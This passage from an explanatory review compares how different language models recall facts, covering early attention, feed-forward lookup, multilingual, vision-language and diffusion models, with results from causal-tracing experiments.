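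The number of layers this takes depends on how a model represents word order. Busigin and Pinter report 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary position encoding, which include GPT-J, Llama and Qwen, and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions, such as GPT-2. Doing the same work in fewer layers could give GPT-J and Qwen a sharper attention peak than GPT-2 XL. But most of the Llama models in the comparison lack such a peak, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

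### Subjects of a single token

If early attention mainly assembles names, its effect should be much smaller for "France", which is a single token with no parts to join, than for "South Korea". Attention weights are consistent with this. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) reports that attention to the previous token is high in the first two or three layers and then falls by up to about 90%, and that the early peak is significantly lower for single-token words.

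Choe and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts about one-token subjects. The early feed-forward effect persisted in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, and the Qwen-based models still showed a stronger early attention effect than the GPT models. The researchers conclude that reliance on early attention is intrinsic to Qwen. The effect also increased in all the models at the token right after the subject, and the researchers think recall may continue there.

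This is good evidence that joining names does not explain the whole attention effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B. But the paper compares Qwen with GPT models and does not report how much the effect shrank when the names became shorter, so joining names may still account for much of it.

The remaining effect could also arise without attention storing facts. A head at "France" can attend to "France" itself and add a transformed copy of its vector to the residual stream. Restoring that copy after noise brings back the identity of the country, which later layers can use to find the capital. The subject can also change how strongly a head attends to earlier words, such as "capital of". Attention would contain the fact only if its output already favoured Paris over Rome.

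Country names would allow a more exact comparison. One set of prompts could swap France for Italy, and another South Korea for North Korea, measuring the logit difference between the two capitals each time. If restoring early attention had a large effect for the Koreas but hardly any for France and Italy, joining the words within a name would explain it. If the effect were similar for both pairs, early attention would have to be doing something other than joining words. Direct logit attribution could then show whether its output for "France" already raises the logit for Paris, but only if the output map can decode that information.

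The cause of the difference between families is also unclear. Choe and colleagues compared feed-forward width, number of attention heads, attention type and vocabulary size, but none of these separates Qwen from the other families. For instance, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B have feed-forward layers of similar width (14,336 and 13,824 neurons) but show opposite patterns.

The pattern seems to persist through further training. DeepSeek's versions generally resemble the models they started from, and *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found the secondary attention effect in Dream, a diffusion model trained from Qwen's weights. Qwen's original training may therefore matter more than its architecture. Qwen models may process subjects differently in other ways, since the minimal paths ended later in Qwen3 8B than in Llama 3.1 8B.

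### Multilingual models

Fierro and colleagues traced facts in three models, in English and up to ten other languages. XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion) are decoder-only models like GPT-2. mT5 (3.7 billion) has a separate encoder, in which every token can attend to the whole sentence, and a decoder that generates the answer, using cross-attention to access the encoder's output. The English tests used 1,812 facts for XGLM, 2,332 for EuroLLM and 1,543 for mT5.

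EuroLLM had the familiar feed-forward effect at the last subject token in its early layers. In mT5, the effect extended across all 24 encoder layers, and the first subject token was almost as important as the last. This is plausible in an encoder, since the first token can also attend to the whole name. XGLM had no early effect in its feed-forward or attention layers, even for English. Training on many languages cannot alone explain why XGLM lacks the effect, because EuroLLM is also multilingual.

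In all three networks, late attention and feed-forward layers both had strong effects at the last position, whereas in GPT-2 XL the late-layer effects there came mostly from attention.

These results are based on the right answer's logit. When the researchers measured its probability instead, attention at the last subject token in EuroLLM appeared more important than the feed-forward layers at the last position, but they think this overestimates attention's importance. Choe and colleagues measured probability in their restoration test, so their result for early attention in Qwen might also look different with logits.

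Fierro and colleagues also found that the last-position vector can specify the language of the answer before it specifies the answer itself. They copied this vector from an English prompt into a Russian prompt with the same relation but a different subject, for example from a question about France's capital into one about Germany's. In EuroLLM, 63.5% of these pairs produced the answer for the Russian prompt's subject, but in English. The figure was 51.4% in XGLM and 36.1% in mT5.

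In another test, the two prompts had the same subject but different relations. EuroLLM answered the English prompt's question in Russian for 61.7% of pairs, so at some layers the vector specifies the relation but not yet the language. This happened for only 6.3% of pairs in mT5, where the relation and the language seem to arrive at about the same depth. In the two decoder-only models, the last position therefore receives the relation first, then the language, and then the answer.

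### Pictures in place of names

Models that process images and text usually convert a picture into a series of vectors, which the language model receives alongside the tokens of the question. *Too Late to Recall* (Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 such models with their text-only base models, or with the same model given text if it had no separate base. Each comparison used 1,000 questions about a person, place or object, such as which country a glacier is in. The researchers discarded questions if the model could not identify the subject of the picture.

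Eleven of the 14 models recalled fewer facts from pictures than from names. The table shows the accuracy of six of them.

| Model | Name | Picture | Name, with written reasoning | Picture, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| Pixtral-12B | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
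| Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

When the subject was given by name, the text models tested used early attention and feed-forward layers at the subject's tokens, then middle and late layers at the last position. When the subject was shown in a picture, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both sets of layers, but three LLaVA models used only the middle and late layers at the last position.

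To find out why, Venhoff and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise 50 kinds of object from each layer's vectors. Accuracy was poor until the middle to late layers in the LLaVA models, but high throughout in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They conclude that the LLaVA models identify the subject only after the layers that could have supplied facts about it. Written reasoning may help because the model can first write the subject's name, which then passes through the early layers as text.

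For each LLaVA model, the researchers tested this explanation on 100 questions that the text model had answered correctly and the LLaVA model had not. Copying the text model's early feed-forward outputs for the name into the LLaVA model corrected 35% of the answers on average. Copying them to random positions corrected 16%, so only part of the gain depends on the choice of position. The researchers also chose positions where they expected the copied outputs to favour the text model's answer, which probably inflates the 35% somewhat.

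Paraselli and colleagues propose that Gemma-3-12B takes longer to recognise a subject in a picture than in text. The classifier results seem to conflict with this, but both could be right because recognising a kind of object is easier than identifying a particular person or building.

### Diffusion language models

A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text, and each position can attend to both earlier and later positions. In "France has the capital city", the vector at "France" can therefore contain information about the relation, which is impossible in GPT-2 because the relation comes after "France". The diffusion model also predicts the answer at a masked position instead of after the last token.

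In *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) traced facts in two diffusion language models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. They replaced the subject with mask tokens, which is less artificial than adding noise because these models are trained on text containing mask tokens. The table shows how much of the right answer's lost probability they recovered in LLaDA-8B.

| Outputs restored at the subject's tokens | Probability recovered |
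|---|---|
| Attention in layer 0 | 24% |
| Feed-forward layer 0 | −2% |
| Feed-forward layers 1 to 8 | 78% |
| Attention in layer 0 and feed-forward layers 1 to 8 | 94% |

No single feed-forward layer recovered more than about 3%, so the lookup is spread over several layers, as in most autoregressive models.

Guo and colleagues conclude that early attention here adds the relation to the subject's vector, which is a different role from joining names, and that feed-forward layers then look up the fact. In layer 0, the attention output kept 84% of its effect when the subject's tokens could attend only to the relation, and 21% when they could attend only to one another.

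A separate experiment supports the first step more directly. The researchers used the vectors at subjects' positions to search a collection of short factual texts, with four relations for each subject. When they subtracted the information that layer-0 attention had brought from the relation's tokens, the search still found the right subject in every case but found the right relation only at chance level. Inserting the information from a different relation redirected the search towards that relation.

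In LLaDA-8B, which has 32 layers, the fact stays at the subject's position for most of the network. Up to about layer 24, restoring the subject's vectors recovered 70 to 90% of the lost probability, while restoring the vector at the masked position recovered almost none. Between layers 25 and 28, the pattern reversed. Restoring the subject's vectors in layers 0 to 8 recovered 95%, but only 2% when the researchers held them at their corrupted values in layers 18 to 25. The masked position therefore depends on information that is still in the subject's vectors in those later layers. Dream-7B showed a similar late transfer.

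### Stable and variable parts of the account

The transfer of information in late layers from the subject to the position that produces the answer is the most consistent finding across models. It appears in decoder-only models and in the two diffusion models, although the relative contributions of late attention and late feed-forward layers vary. Feed-forward layers also commonly process information at the subject, but this processing is missing in XGLM, extends through the whole encoder in mT5, and largely fails for pictures in the LLaVA models.

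The role of early attention varies most, both between models and between tests of the same model. It can join the parts of a name, carry the subject's identity or bring in the relation, and restoring its output does not show which of these it is doing. The position where the relation meets the subject also depends on the model's design. In EuroLLM and XGLM, the relation first reaches the final position, and the model then extracts the answer. In LLaDA-8B, the relation reaches the subject's position in the first layer.
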